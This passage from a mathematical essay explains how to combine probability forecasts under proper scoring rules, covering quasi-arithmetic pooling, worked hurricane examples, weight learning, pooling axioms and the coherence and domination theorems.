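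One informal argument is that choosing a scoring rule means judging which probabilities are far apart, and that the same judgement should guide how we combine forecasts. For example, the logarithmic rule treats 1% and 0.01% as very different, and its equal-weight pool of the two is about 0.1%. The quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same, and its equal-weight pool is about 0.5%.

### Three forecasts of a hurricane

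Neyman and Roughgarden imagine a meteorologist who has to tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three weather models, which the meteorologist trusts equally, give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%.

The linear pool gives 35%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds, which are 1/9, 1/3 and 7/3. Their product is 7/81, whose cube root is 0.442, equivalent to a probability of 30.7%. Quasi-arithmetic pooling with the spherical rule gives 38.0%.

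Suppose the governor pays the meteorologist by the logarithmic score, and the meteorologist pays each model's owner a third of that model's logarithmic score. (The scores are negative, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change what the meteorologist keeps.) If the meteorologist reports 30.7% and the storm hits, the report scores −1.182 and the payments to the owners total −1.349. If the storm misses, the report scores −0.366 and the payments total −0.532. The meteorologist keeps 0.166 either way.

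The next table shows the gain from several reports, first when all payments use the logarithmic rule and then when they all use the quadratic rule.

| Report | Logarithmic: hit | Logarithmic: miss | Quadratic: hit | Quadratic: miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.038 | 0.245 | −0.150 | 0.250 |
| 30.7% | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.013 | 0.187 |
| 35% | 0.299 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 50% | 0.655 | −0.161 | 0.475 | −0.125 |

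Under each rule, the matching pool gives the same gain whether or not the storm hits. Any other report gives a smaller gain in one of the two cases.

### The general result

For any report p, let u(p, j) = s(p, j) − Σ w_i s(p_i, j) be the gain when outcome j occurs. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool is the only report that maximises the smallest gain over all outcomes, a property known as max-min optimality. The pool's gain is the same for every outcome and is positive unless all experts with positive weight agree. The theorem holds for every continuous strictly proper rule for which the pool always exists.

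The proof has three steps.

1. By the formula for proper rules, the score for outcome j is G(q) − ⟨g(q), q⟩, which is the same for every outcome, plus the entry of g(q) for j. The entries of g(p*) match the weighted average of the experts' entries, so they cancel when we subtract the experts' scores. The gain is therefore the same for every outcome.
2. Because the gain is constant, we can find it by averaging over outcomes with any probabilities we like. If we use p* itself, each expert's expected score falls short of the pool's by D(p*, p_i). The gain is therefore Σ w_i D(p*, p_i), which is positive unless every expert with positive weight reported p*.
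3. Suppose another report q had a smallest gain at least as large. Then q would score at least as well as p* for every outcome. Someone who believed p* would expect to do at least as well by reporting q, which contradicts strict propriety.

We can also see this by drawing planes that touch the graph of G. Each expert's scores are the heights of the plane that touches G at that expert's forecast. The weighted average of these planes never rises above G. If we move it straight up until it touches the graph, it touches at p*, and the distance we moved it is the gain.

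The theorem compares the pool's score with the experts' weighted average score, which is the score we would expect from picking an expert at random with probabilities equal to the weights. The pool can still score worse than the best expert. If the hurricane hits, the model that forecast a 70% chance scores −0.357, while the pool scores −1.182.

The same result shows how experts could collude. If the governor paid the three models' owners directly by the logarithmic score, they could all report 30.7% and raise their total payment by 0.499, whether or not the storm hit. Chun and Shachter noticed in 2011 that experts can do this for yes/no events. Neyman and Roughgarden add that no other way of colluding guarantees the experts more. They therefore suggest that organisers who expect collusion should choose the scoring rule whose pool they would want to receive.

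### The least divergence from the experts

The quasi-arithmetic pool is also the forecast x that minimises Σ w_i D(x, p_i). The gradient of this sum with respect to x is g(x) − Σ w_i g(p_i), which is zero at the pool. The sum is strictly convex in x, so the minimum is unique. Each term treats x as the truth and the expert's forecast p_i as the report. An expert chosen with probabilities w_i would therefore have a smaller expected loss if the pool were the truth than if any other forecast were.

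If we reverse the arguments and minimise Σ w_i D(p_i, x) over x, the answer is the linear pool, Σ w_i p_i, for every strictly proper rule. Each D(p_i, x) equals G(p_i) − S(x; p_i), and only the second term depends on x, so we need to maximise Σ w_i S(x; p_i). Because the expected score is linear in the truth, this sum is the expected score of x when outcomes follow the linear pool. Strict propriety makes it highest when x is the linear pool. In this version, we assume that one of the experts is exactly right and choose what to report without knowing which one.

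The table shows both sums for the hurricane forecasts, using the logarithmic divergence.

| Pooled forecast x | Average D(x, p_i) | Average D(p_i, x) |
|---|---|---|
| 30.7% | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| 35% | 0.171 | 0.148 |

Neyman suggests thinking of the first argument of a divergence as the better-informed estimate. On this reading, the pool should come first if it is better informed than any single expert, and second if it stands in for an unknown expert who has the right answer. The quadratic divergence is symmetric, so both orders give the linear pool.

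### Learning the weights

So far we have assumed that the weights are given. When the same experts forecast many events, we can learn the weights from the scores, because for any given forecasts and outcome the score of the quasi-arithmetic pool is a concave function of the weights. This follows from the previous two results, which together give

s(p*, j) = Σ w_i s(p_i, j) + min over x of Σ w_i D(x, p_i).

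The first term is linear in the weights. The second is the lowest of many linear functions of the weights, so it is concave.

Whether the score is a concave function of the experts' weights depends on matching the pool to the scoring rule. In a counterexample from Neyman and Roughgarden, two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and it happens. The logarithmic pool with equal weights is 25%, which has a quadratic score of −1.125. The experts' own quadratic scores are −1.62 and −0.5, which average −1.06. Each expert's forecast is the pool with all the weight on that expert, so a concave score would be at least −1.06 at equal weights. Linear pooling can also lose concavity under the spherical rule.

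A concave function has no separate local peaks that could trap a search for the best weights. After each outcome, the organiser can find the direction in which changing the weights would have raised the score most steeply, move them a little that way, and adjust them so that they are nonnegative and add up to one. This method is called online gradient descent. Neyman and Roughgarden show that after T events with m experts,

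(total score with the best fixed weights) − (total score with the learned weights) ≤ 3M√(mT),

where M is an upper bound on the length of g. The difference on the left is the regret. It grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per event shrinks towards zero.

The bound requires a bounded scoring rule for which the pool always exists. It needs no assumptions about how the forecasts and outcomes arise, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. The comparison is with the best fixed mixture of experts chosen with hindsight, which is a demanding standard because that mixture can do much better than the best single expert.

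The bound is loose as a worst-case guarantee, though. Under the quadratic rule, where scores run from −2 to 0, M can be 2, so with three experts and 10,000 events the average regret is at most 0.104 per event. The bound doesn't cover the logarithmic rule, whose scores and exposures are unbounded. Neyman's thesis gives a separate guarantee for logarithmic pooling.

The experts can also set the weights themselves by betting. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) applies this to large language models. Each model reports a forecast and a wager w, and the wagers become the weights in the pool. The payout is w × (score − baseline − cw), where the baseline depends only on the other models' reports and c is a positive constant. If a model's expected score, according to its own forecast, is A above the baseline, its expected payout is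 wA − cw². This is highest at w = A/(2c), or at w = 0 if A is negative, in which case the model has no weight in the pool.

If the baseline is the average of the other models' scores, the max-min theorem implies that a participant who knows those models' forecasts can make a sure profit from a small enough wager by reporting the quasi-arithmetic pool of those forecasts. Luo and colleagues prove that their mechanism has this weakness. They also offer a version that uses the score of the other models' average forecast as the baseline. This removes the sure profit, but it means a participant can expect to earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

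### Other demands on a pooling method

Much of the older literature starts from properties that a pooling method should have rather than from a scoring rule. One is eventwise independence, which requires the pooled probability of an outcome to depend only on the probabilities the experts gave to that outcome. Linear pooling has this property, but logarithmic pooling does not. In the weather example, the experts gave sun 60% and 75%, and the logarithmic pool was 75%. If we merge cloud and rain into "no sun" before pooling, the logarithmic pool for sun falls to 68%, while the linear pool stays at 67.5%.

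Another property, external Bayesianity, requires that when everyone interprets new evidence in the same way, updating the experts' forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose a satellite image arrives that is four times as likely if the hurricane will hit Miami as if it will miss. With logarithmic pooling, the pooled probability of a hit is 63.9% in either order. With linear pooling, it is 59.4% if the models update first and 68.3% if the meteorologist pools first.

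Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 that, for more than two outcomes, only linear pooling is eventwise independent and keeps any forecast on which all the experts agree. Linear pooling is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight, so a method that uses more than one expert's forecast can't have all three properties. Choosing between these properties is similar to choosing between scoring rules. Someone has a reason to prefer linear pooling if they expect to regroup outcomes, or logarithmic pooling if they expect a stream of shared evidence.

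We might also want a pool of calibrated forecasts to be calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg point out that averaging can lose calibration. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and we average a perfect forecaster's forecasts with those of someone who always says 40%. The average is 70% on every rainy day and 20% on every dry day, so it always rains after a forecast of 70% and never after one of 20%.

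A weighted average of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the experts with positive weight always agree. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q = Σ w_i P_i be the weighted average of the calibrated forecasts P_i. Calibration implies that E[Y P_i] = E[P_i²], so E[YQ] = Σ w_i E[P_i²]. This exceeds E[Q²] by E[Σ w_i (P_i − Q)²], which is positive if experts with positive weight sometimes disagree. In that case Q isn't calibrated, because calibration would require E[YQ] = E[Q²].

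The excess also shows that the average is typically too cautious, because outcomes vary more steeply with Q than they would if Q were calibrated. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) cites a related theorem that Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 and the formula they proposed for recalibrating the average.

Averaging forecasts can improve their score even when it makes their calibration worse. In DeGroot's example, each expert has an average quadratic score of −0.375, while the average of their forecasts scores a better −0.328. The average forecast is badly calibrated, since the event always happens when the forecast is ¼ or ¾ and never happens when it is ½. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives the same three forecasts, so it is just as badly calibrated. Someone who knew this record could recalibrate either pool and predict every outcome correctly.

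### When each pooling rule gives the right answer

The right way to combine identical forecasts can depend on the evidence behind them. In an example from Neyman, a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and both report a 2/3 chance that the next toss will too. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different tosses. Linear and logarithmic pooling give 2/3 in both cases.

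Tammet and colleagues therefore begin with how the reports arise and derive the pooling rule that gives the correct probability. For yes/no questions and two reports, three of their cases are:

- Alternative cases call for averaging. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" could equally well mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts, and the answer is yes with probability 30% under one reading and 80% under the other. The overall probability is 55%.
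- Independent evidence calls for multiplying the odds, provided that both experts started at 50% and that their evidence is independent both when the answer is yes and when it is no. Two reports of 80% then combine to 94%. If the experts started from some other common probability, we have to divide the product by the starting odds so that they count only once.
- Shared evidence calls for logarithmic pooling with equal weights, since both experts are repeating the same report. The same method is right if the experts have independent evidence but each reports twice the log-odds it justifies, again starting from 50%.

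In the coin example, multiplying the odds gives 80% for the two different tosses. This is too high because the tosses are independent given the coin's bias but not given the result of the next toss.

Tammet and colleagues simulated these situations to measure how much using the wrong rule lowers the logarithmic score. The table shows the average loss, in bits per question, compared with reporting the correct probability.

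| Situation | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

When the evidence is independent, averaging the reports loses 0.089 bits per bet. After 100 bets, one of Kelly's gamblers who averaged them would have about 1/478 as much money as one who used the correct probability. Multiplying the odds for alternative cases is worse than always saying 50%, which loses 0.060 bits.

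The choice of strictly proper scoring rule doesn't affect how we should combine forecasts if we know how the reports arise. We can then work out the probability of the event given all the reports, and every strictly proper rule gives that probability the best expected score. Quasi-arithmetic pooling is more useful when we have the forecasts and some idea of whom to trust but don't know how the evidence overlaps, because its guarantee holds however the reports arose. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that when experts all give the same probability, keeping it can be a mistake if they reached it from different evidence.

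One remedy is to extremise: pool the forecasts, then move the result further from the experts' starting point. For a yes/no event with a starting point of 50%, this multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than one. The correct factor is exactly m if the m experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, and one if they all have the same evidence.

When the evidence only partly overlaps, there may be no single factor that is always right. Tammet and colleagues simulated two experts who each saw one shared observation and one of their own. The best single factor was 1.2, and using it still lost 0.044 bits per question, because the right adjustment depended on what the experts had seen each time.

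## What does continuity require of a method for combining forecasts?

Quasi-arithmetic pooling requires a forecast whose exposure is the weighted average of the experts' exposures. With two outcomes, exactly one such forecast exists if the scoring rule is strictly proper and its scores are finite and change continuously with the forecast. With more outcomes, such a forecast may not exist under some continuous rules. If a combined forecast breaks the laws of probability, continuity also ensures that some coherent forecast would score better whatever happens.

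### At most one solution

The equation is g(p*) = Σ w_i g(p_i), where g is the gradient of G. Strict convexity rules out a second solution. For any two different forecasts p and q,

G(p) > G(q) + ⟨g(q), p − q⟩ and G(q) > G(p) + ⟨g(p), q − p⟩.

Adding the two inequalities gives ⟨g(p) − g(q), p − q⟩ > 0. If p and q had the same exposure, up to a constant added to every entry, the left side would be zero, because the entries of p − q add up to zero. So two different forecasts can't have the same exposure. The argument also holds for rules where G has kinks.

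### Two outcomes and the kinked rule

For a yes/no event, g is the slope of G. This slope rises with the forecast and is continuous whenever the score is. The average of the slopes at the experts' forecasts lies between the lowest and highest of those slopes, so a continuous slope must equal that average at some forecast between the experts' lowest and highest forecasts.

The kinked rule from earlier, with G(x) = x² + |x − ½|, has no such guarantee. Suppose two experts with equal weights forecast 40% and 70%. The slopes of G at these forecasts are −0.2 and 2.4, which average 1.1. But the slope jumps from 0 to 2 at ½, so the equation has no solution unless the rule's designer chose a slope of 1.1 at that point.

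We can instead choose the forecast x that minimizes the weighted divergence Σ w_i D(x, p_i), which gives the same answer as the equation whenever the equation has a solution. Here the sum is x² + |x − ½| − 1.1x plus a constant. It falls until x reaches ½ and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at ½. The sum is 0.025 at ½, 0.0825 at 45% and 0.0725 at 55%.

Neyman and Roughgarden use this minimum to define a generalised pool. They assume a continuous score, but the minimum can exist without that assumption. The set of all forecasts is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches a lowest value. So if the experts' own scores are finite, the minimum exists whenever G is continuous everywhere, including the boundary, even if G has a kink. Strict convexity then makes the minimum unique.

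However, the kink removes the pool's guaranteed gain. The experts' scores average 0.775 if it rains and −0.325 if it stays dry. If the designer chose a slope of 1 at ½, a report of ½ scores 0.75 if it rains and −0.25 if it stays dry, so it falls 0.025 short of the experts' average if it rains. No other report guarantees a gain either, because reports below ½ score less than 0.25 if it rains and reports above ½ score less than −0.75 if it stays dry.

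### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, exposures lie in a plane instead of on a line, and the region of exposures a rule can produce may have an edge that curves inward. The average of two points in such a region can fall outside it. Neyman and Roughgarden say that a rule has convex exposure if every weighted average of possible exposures is also a possible exposure. The pooling equation is guaranteed to have a solution if and only if the rule has this property.

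The quadratic rule has convex exposure because its exposures, 2q(j), form a triangle. The logarithmic rule also has convex exposure if all forecasts give every outcome a positive probability. To find the forecast with a given exposure v, we can minimise G(x) − ⟨v, x⟩. Since the logarithmic rule's G becomes infinitely steep at the boundary, the minimum lies inside the boundary, where the exposure must equal v. The same argument covers every rule whose exposure grows without limit at the boundary. One example is G(p) = −Σ ln p(j), whose pool averages the reciprocals of the probabilities.

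Spherical exposures lie on a sphere of radius one, and an average of points on the sphere lies inside it. Adding the same constant to every entry of an exposure gives an equivalent exposure, so we can add a constant that moves the average out to the sphere. Dividing the resulting entries by their sum gives the pooled forecast.

Another family, the Tsallis rules, has G(p) = Σ p(j)^γ with γ above 1, and γ = 2 gives the quadratic rule. To pool forecasts under one of these rules, we raise the probabilities to the power γ − 1, average them across forecasts, add the same constant to every entry and undo the power, choosing the constant so that the results add up to one. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that such a constant always exists if γ is at most 2, but may not exist if γ is larger and there are at least three outcomes.

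The table shows what happens when two equally weighted experts are certain of different outcomes and both rule out the third.

| Rule | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.5 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 3.8% |
| Spherical | 43.9% | 43.9% | 12.3% |
| Tsallis, γ = 3 | No solution | No solution | No solution |

For γ = 3, the averaged squares are ½, ½ and 0. Their square roots add up to 1.41, so the constant would have to be negative to bring the sum down to 1, but then the third entry would have no real square root.

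The spherical pool gives 12.3% to an outcome both experts ruled out because its guarantee covers every outcome. A report of 50%, 50% and 0% would beat the experts' average spherical score by 0.207 if either of the first two outcomes occurred, but would only match it if the third did. The pool beats that average by 0.194 in all three cases.

For γ = 3, minimising the weighted divergence gives 50%, 50% and 0%. The gain is then 0.75 if outcome 1 or 2 occurs and 1.5 if outcome 3 does. Neyman and Roughgarden ask whether a generalised pool always has the highest guaranteed gain. It does if the scores are finite and continuous and experts may report any forecast. No shift of probability can reduce the divergence at its minimum, so the gain is the same for every outcome the pool allows and at least as large for the others. A different report with an equal or higher guaranteed gain would score at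 least as well as the pool on every outcome the pool allows. Someone who believed the pooled forecast would then expect to score at least as well with the other report, which contradicts strict propriety.

If G jumps at the boundary, the divergence may have no minimum. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.1 to the G with γ = 3 whenever a forecast rules out outcome 3. One expert reports 98%, 1% and 1%, and another reports 1%, 98% and 1%. Without the bonus, their generalised pool would be 50%, 50% and 0%. The bonus adds 0.1 to the divergence at that forecast. It adds nothing at forecasts that give outcome 3 a tiny positive probability, so their divergence can come as close as we like to the old minimum without reaching it.

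### Axioms for pooling

The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently characterised quasi-arithmetic means in 1930. Such a mean applies a function f to each number, averages the results and then undoes f. Taking f(x) = x gives the ordinary average, and f(x) = ln x gives the geometric average. Kolmogorov proved that a mean has this form exactly when it has four properties:

- It changes continuously, and rises strictly, as any one of the numbers rises.
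- The order of the numbers doesn't matter.
- The mean of several copies of a number is that number.
- Replacing some of the numbers by copies of their own mean doesn't change the overall mean.

Neyman and Roughgarden extend this result to forecasts with weights. They treat a weight as an amount of evidence, so pooling combines two forecasts and their weights into one forecast with one weight. For yes/no events they use six axioms:

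- Weight additivity: the weight of the pool is the sum of the two weights.
- Commutativity: the order of the two forecasts doesn't matter.
- Associativity: when pooling three forecasts, it doesn't matter which two we pool first.
- Continuity: the pooled probability changes continuously with the weights.
- Idempotence: pooling two equal probabilities gives the same probability.
- Monotonicity: if the total weight is fixed, moving weight to the higher forecast strictly raises the pool.

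A pooling method satisfies these axioms exactly when it is quasi-arithmetic pooling for some continuous, strictly increasing g. The method determines g up to its scale and an added constant.

The proof constructs g from the pooling method. It pools a forecast of 100%, with weight w, and a forecast of 0%, with weight 1 − w, and defines g(p) as the value of w that makes the pool equal p. Continuity ensures that such a weight exists, and monotonicity ensures that there is only one. For a pool of 70%, w is 0.7 under the quadratic rule and 0.763 under the spherical rule.

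An expert who reports p_i with weight w_i is then interchangeable with two experts, one who says 100% with weight w_i g(p_i) and one who says 0% with the rest of the weight. Commutativity and associativity let us group the forecasts of 100% together and the forecasts of 0% together. If the weights add up to one, g of the pooled forecast is the total weight on 100%, Σ w_i g(p_i). Some methods, such as logarithmic pooling, don't allow forecasts of 0% and 100%. For these, Neyman and Roughgarden use two other forecasts as anchors and allow negative weights.

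Continuity in the weights forces g to be strictly increasing, and strict monotonicity forces g to be continuous.

Suppose g is flat between 40% and 60%, which might happen if someone using the forecast would take the same action throughout that range. For example, let g(x) equal x up to 40%, 0.4 from 40% to 60%, and x − 0.2 above 60%. If we pool forecasts of 20% and 80% and gradually move weight to the higher one, the pool rises to 40% as the weights become equal, then jumps to 60%.

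The kinked rule has the opposite problem. Its generalised pool can stay the same when the weights change, which violates monotonicity. If we pool 40% and 70% and give the 70% forecast weight w, the average slope is 2.6w − 0.2. This lies between 0 and 2 when w is between about 0.08 and 0.85, so the pool stays at 50% throughout that range.

Associativity also fails. Suppose the first two experts have weight 1 each and a third expert says 90% with weight 3. Pooling all three at once gives an average slope of 2.12 and a forecast of 56%. If we pool the first two experts first, we get 50% with weight 2. Adding the third expert then gives 54% if we use a slope of 1 at ½. The results differ because the second step uses this slope of 1 in place of the first two experts' average slope of 1.1.

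### Monotonicity with more than two outcomes

Probabilities for a yes/no event lie on a line, so g can increase along it, but forecasts of three outcomes have no such order. An analogous condition is that g changes in the same general direction as the forecast, so that ⟨g(p) − g(q), p − q⟩ > 0 for every pair of different forecasts p and q. Every strictly proper rule meets this condition, but so do some functions that aren't the exposure of any proper rule. One example is the function whose value at p is the arrow from the centre of the triangle of forecasts to p, turned by 80 degrees. The change in this g between any two forecasts is at 80 degrees to the change in the forecast, so the inner product is always positive.

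A stronger condition, cyclical monotonicity, considers loops of forecasts. For any loop x_0, x_1, …, x_k that ends where it began, it requires

Σ ⟨g(x_i) − g(x_(i−1)), x_i⟩ > 0,

unless all the forecasts in the loop are the same.

This condition follows from strict propriety. A score consists of a baseline that depends only on the report, plus the entry of g for the outcome that occurs. Under strict propriety, someone who believes x_i expects a better score from reporting x_i than from reporting x_(i−1). When we add these inequalities around the loop, the baselines cancel and leave the condition above. The 80-degree turn violates it for three forecasts spaced evenly around the centre and taken in one of the two possible directions, so no choice of baselines can make the turn a proper rule.

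A theorem of Rockafellar's implies that a continuous g meets this condition exactly when it is the gradient of a differentiable, strictly convex function. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore base their monotonicity axiom for three or more outcomes on this condition. They also extend continuity to the weights of any number of forecasts and add a subtraction axiom, which requires that if pooling A with B gives the same result as pooling A with C, then B and C are the same. The methods that satisfy all of these axioms are exactly the quasi-arithmetic pools of continuous strictly proper rules with convex exposure.

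### Zeros and vetoes

Logarithmic pooling multiplies powers of the experts' probabilities, so any expert with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. Suppose 99 experts say there is a 50% chance of rain and one says 0%. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0%. If the last expert had said one in a million, it would be 46.6%, and even a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would only lower it to 9.1%.

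A veto also makes the pool discontinuous in the weights. If the last expert has zero weight, the pool is 50%, but any positive weight makes it 0%.

Minimising divergence produces the same vetoes. Under the logarithmic rule, D(x, p_i) is infinite if x gives positive probability to an outcome that expert i ruled out. The minimising forecast therefore gives zero probability to every vetoed outcome and pools the forecasts over the rest. If the experts together veto every outcome, the weighted divergence is infinite for every x, so there is no pooled forecast.

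This happens when one expert is certain of rain and another is certain of dry weather. Neyman and Roughgarden note that pooling these forecasts would amount to adding plus infinity and minus infinity.

Taking a limit doesn't help, because the result depends on how the experts approach certainty. Suppose the first expert gives dry weather a tiny probability a, and the second gives rain a tiny probability b. With equal weights, the pooled odds of rain are about √(b/a). Rain forecasts of 99.99% and 1% pool to 91%, while forecasts of 99% and 0.01% pool to 9%. If b is always k² times a, the odds approach k as both experts become certain, and k can be any positive number.

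With three outcomes, the logarithmic pool can be close to certain of an outcome that both experts thought very unlikely. Suppose one expert gives outcome 1 a probability of about 99.9%, outcome 2 a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and outcome 3 a probability of 0.1%. The other expert swaps the probabilities of the first two outcomes. The pool then gives outcome 3 a probability of 98%. This is reasonable if each expert has strong independent evidence against the other's favourite, as in the example of the monster under the bed, but much less reasonable if the 10⁻¹⁰ was a careless way to write "very unlikely".

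An organiser can avoid infinities by requiring experts to give every outcome a probability of at least 1%. The logarithmic pool then also gives every outcome at least 1%, because a geometric average is never below its smallest entry, and rescaling the averages to add up to one never lowers them. Two experts who would have been certain of opposite outcomes now report 99% and 1% for the same outcome, which pool to 50%. That figure comes from the organiser's choice of limits rather than from how sure the experts were.

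### Combined forecasts that don't add up

Some ways of combining forecasts give results that aren't probability distributions. Suppose three experts forecast three outcomes, and we take the median probability for each outcome. If the experts report (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the medians are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.8.

We can still score these numbers by treating each outcome as a separate yes/no event. The table uses the quadratic rule, with one squared error per outcome, and compares the medians with two versions adjusted to add up to one.

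| Forecast | Outcome 1 occurs | Outcome 2 occurs | Outcome 3 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians: 50%, 20%, 10% | −0.300 | −0.900 | −1.100 |
| Add equal amounts: 56.7%, 26.7%, 16.7% | −0.287 | −0.887 | −1.087 |
| Scale up: 62.5%, 25%, 12.5% | −0.219 | −0.969 | −1.219 |

Adding the same amount to each median raises the score by 0.013 whichever outcome occurs, but scaling the medians up proportionally lowers the score if outcome 2 or 3 occurs.

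One forecast dominates another if it scores better whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one, and that no forecast dominates a coherent one. Their proof applies to additive scores, which sum a separate score for each event, when each event's rule is continuous and strictly proper. Bruno de Finetti had shown the same result earlier for the quadratic rule.

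The events don't have to be mutually exclusive. In one of Predd and colleagues' examples, event E can happen only if F does, but a forecaster gives E a 95% chance and F a 55% chance. Giving E 60% and F 90% would score better whether both events happen, only F happens, or neither happens.

The proof uses divergence again. Write each possible outcome as a list v, with 1 for the events that happen and 0 for those that don't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. Given an incoherent forecast f, let c be the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence D(c, f). Then for every possible outcome v,

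D(v, c) ≤ D(v, f) − D(c, f).

When v occurs, a forecast's score is an amount that depends only on v, minus the divergence from v to the forecast. Moving from f to c therefore raises the score by at least D(c, f), whichever outcome occurs.

The choice of c depends on the scoring rule. If we give each event a logarithmic score, we change the medians to about 59.3%, 26.7% and 13.9% by following the proof, which improves the score by 0.038 whichever outcome occurs. But this forecast doesn't dominate the medians under the quadratic rule, because it scores −0.908 if outcome 2 occurs. The quadratic correction also doesn't dominate the medians under the logarithmic rule.

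### Domination without continuity

Predd and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds for discontinuous rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that it doesn't. Their counterexample takes the quadratic score for each event and subtracts half a point if the event happens after a report of ½ or less, or if it doesn't happen after a report above ½. This is the quadratic rule with a side bet half the size of the one in the kinked rule.

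Suppose a forecaster gives rain 60% and dry weather 70%. Both probabilities are above ½, so the forecaster loses exactly one of the two side bets whatever happens. The total score is −1.15 if it rains and −0.95 if it stays dry. A coherent forecaster who thinks one outcome is more likely loses both bets if the other occurs, scoring below −1.5. A coherent forecaster who says 50% for both scores −1 either way, which is worse than −0.95 in dry weather. So no coherent forecast dominates this incoherent one.

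Other incoherent forecasts do dominate it. For example, giving rain 55% and dry weather 65% scores −1.125 if it rains and −0.925 if it stays dry. Choosing at random between coherent forecasts can also dominate it. If the forecaster gives rain 51% with probability 0.4 and 49% otherwise, with the remainder on dry weather each time, the expected scores are −1.104 if it rains and −0.896 if it stays dry. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every incoherent forecast has a dominating forecast even when the rule is discontinuous, if randomised forecasts are allowed.

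### Domination without additivity

Richard Pettigrew's proof that domination doesn't require an additive score had flaws, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss later independently found correct proofs for continuous scoring rules. Their proofs still require that anyone with coherent beliefs expect a better score from reporting them than from any incoherent report. Nielsen's version allows coherent reports to tie in expected score.

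The proof in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* treats a forecast's scores for the possible outcomes as the coordinates of a point.

1. Start with the point for an incoherent forecast. Whatever coherent beliefs someone holds, they expect less from this forecast than from their own. If no weighted average of coherent forecasts' points were better for every outcome, a flat surface would separate those averages from the points that are. The surface would correspond to a belief under which the incoherent forecast did at least as well as every coherent one, which is impossible. So some average is better for every outcome.
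2. Now improve this average as far as possible. It ends up on the edge of the set of averages, where a flat surface corresponding to some belief touches the set. By strict propriety, that surface touches only one coherent forecast's point, so the improved average must be that point.

The second step needs continuity so that no points are missing from the edge. If some are missing, the only option may be an average, and hence a randomised forecast.

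Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, works out how much continuity we need. If all the scores of coherent forecasts are finite, every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one, however the rule extends to incoherent forecasts, exactly when the edge meets one condition. Each point on the part of the edge that faces towards higher scores for every outcome must be the score of a coherent forecast or a limit of such scores.

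The kinked rule fails this condition. At ½, the score for rain jumps from 0.25 to 1.25, and the score for dry weather falls from 0.25 to −0.75. The edge includes the straight line between the points before and after the jump, but only a report of exactly ½ has a score on that line. If the slope at ½ is 1, an incoherent report that scored 0.79 in rain and −0.31 in dry weather would not be dominated, even though anyone with coherent beliefs would expect a lower score from it than from an honest report.

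The missing points also explain why pooling 40% and 70% failed. A report of ½ with a slope of 1.1 would have scored 0.8 or −0.3, depending on the outcome, and that pair of scores is a point on the same line.

If some scores are infinite, Pruss also requires G to have no jump where forecasts with finite scores approach a forecast with an infinite score. The earlier rule that gave a bonus for certainty breaks this requirement.

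But a rule can be discontinuous and still guarantee domination. Pruss starts with a continuous rule whose scores are all finite. Whenever a forecast gives an outcome zero probability, Pruss lowers the forecast's score for that outcome, either to a fixed low number or to minus infinity. The new rule is discontinuous at every such forecast. It still guarantees domination because forecasts that give every outcome a positive probability keep their old scores, and these come as close as we like to the scores that the change removed.

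## How much does the choice of rule matter with real forecasts?

The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules often rank real forecasters similarly. The ranking can change a lot if some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, or if the rule gives more weight to one end of the probability scale. In a short contest, luck can reorder forecasters of similar skill under any rule.

On a single yes/no question, all strictly proper rules rank two forecasters the same way, because each rule gives the higher score to whoever gave the outcome more probability. Over a series of questions, the rankings can differ, because the rules differ in how much a better forecast on one question offsets a worse one on another.

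### A family of rules applied to world events

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared rules using forecasts from a public website, where volunteers chose questions about events such as changes of leader and new conflicts between nations. They scored the forecasts with the beta family of rules, which has two settings, α and β. As in earlier sections, we can describe a rule by the weight G″(c) it gives to each threshold c. In the beta family this weight is

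G″(c) = c^(α − 1) (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives every threshold the same weight, which is the quadratic rule. Setting both to 0 gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is the logarithmic rule. If α and β are equal and very large, almost all the weight is near 50%, and the rule does little more than count how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. Unequal values move the weight towards one end. The ratio α/(α + β) then represents the loss from a false alarm, scaled so that the losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to one.

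For example, α = 1 and β = 3 put most of the weight on low thresholds. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores −0.164 and one of 40% scores −0.032. If it doesn't happen, forecasts of 70% and 100% score almost the same, −0.076 and −0.083.

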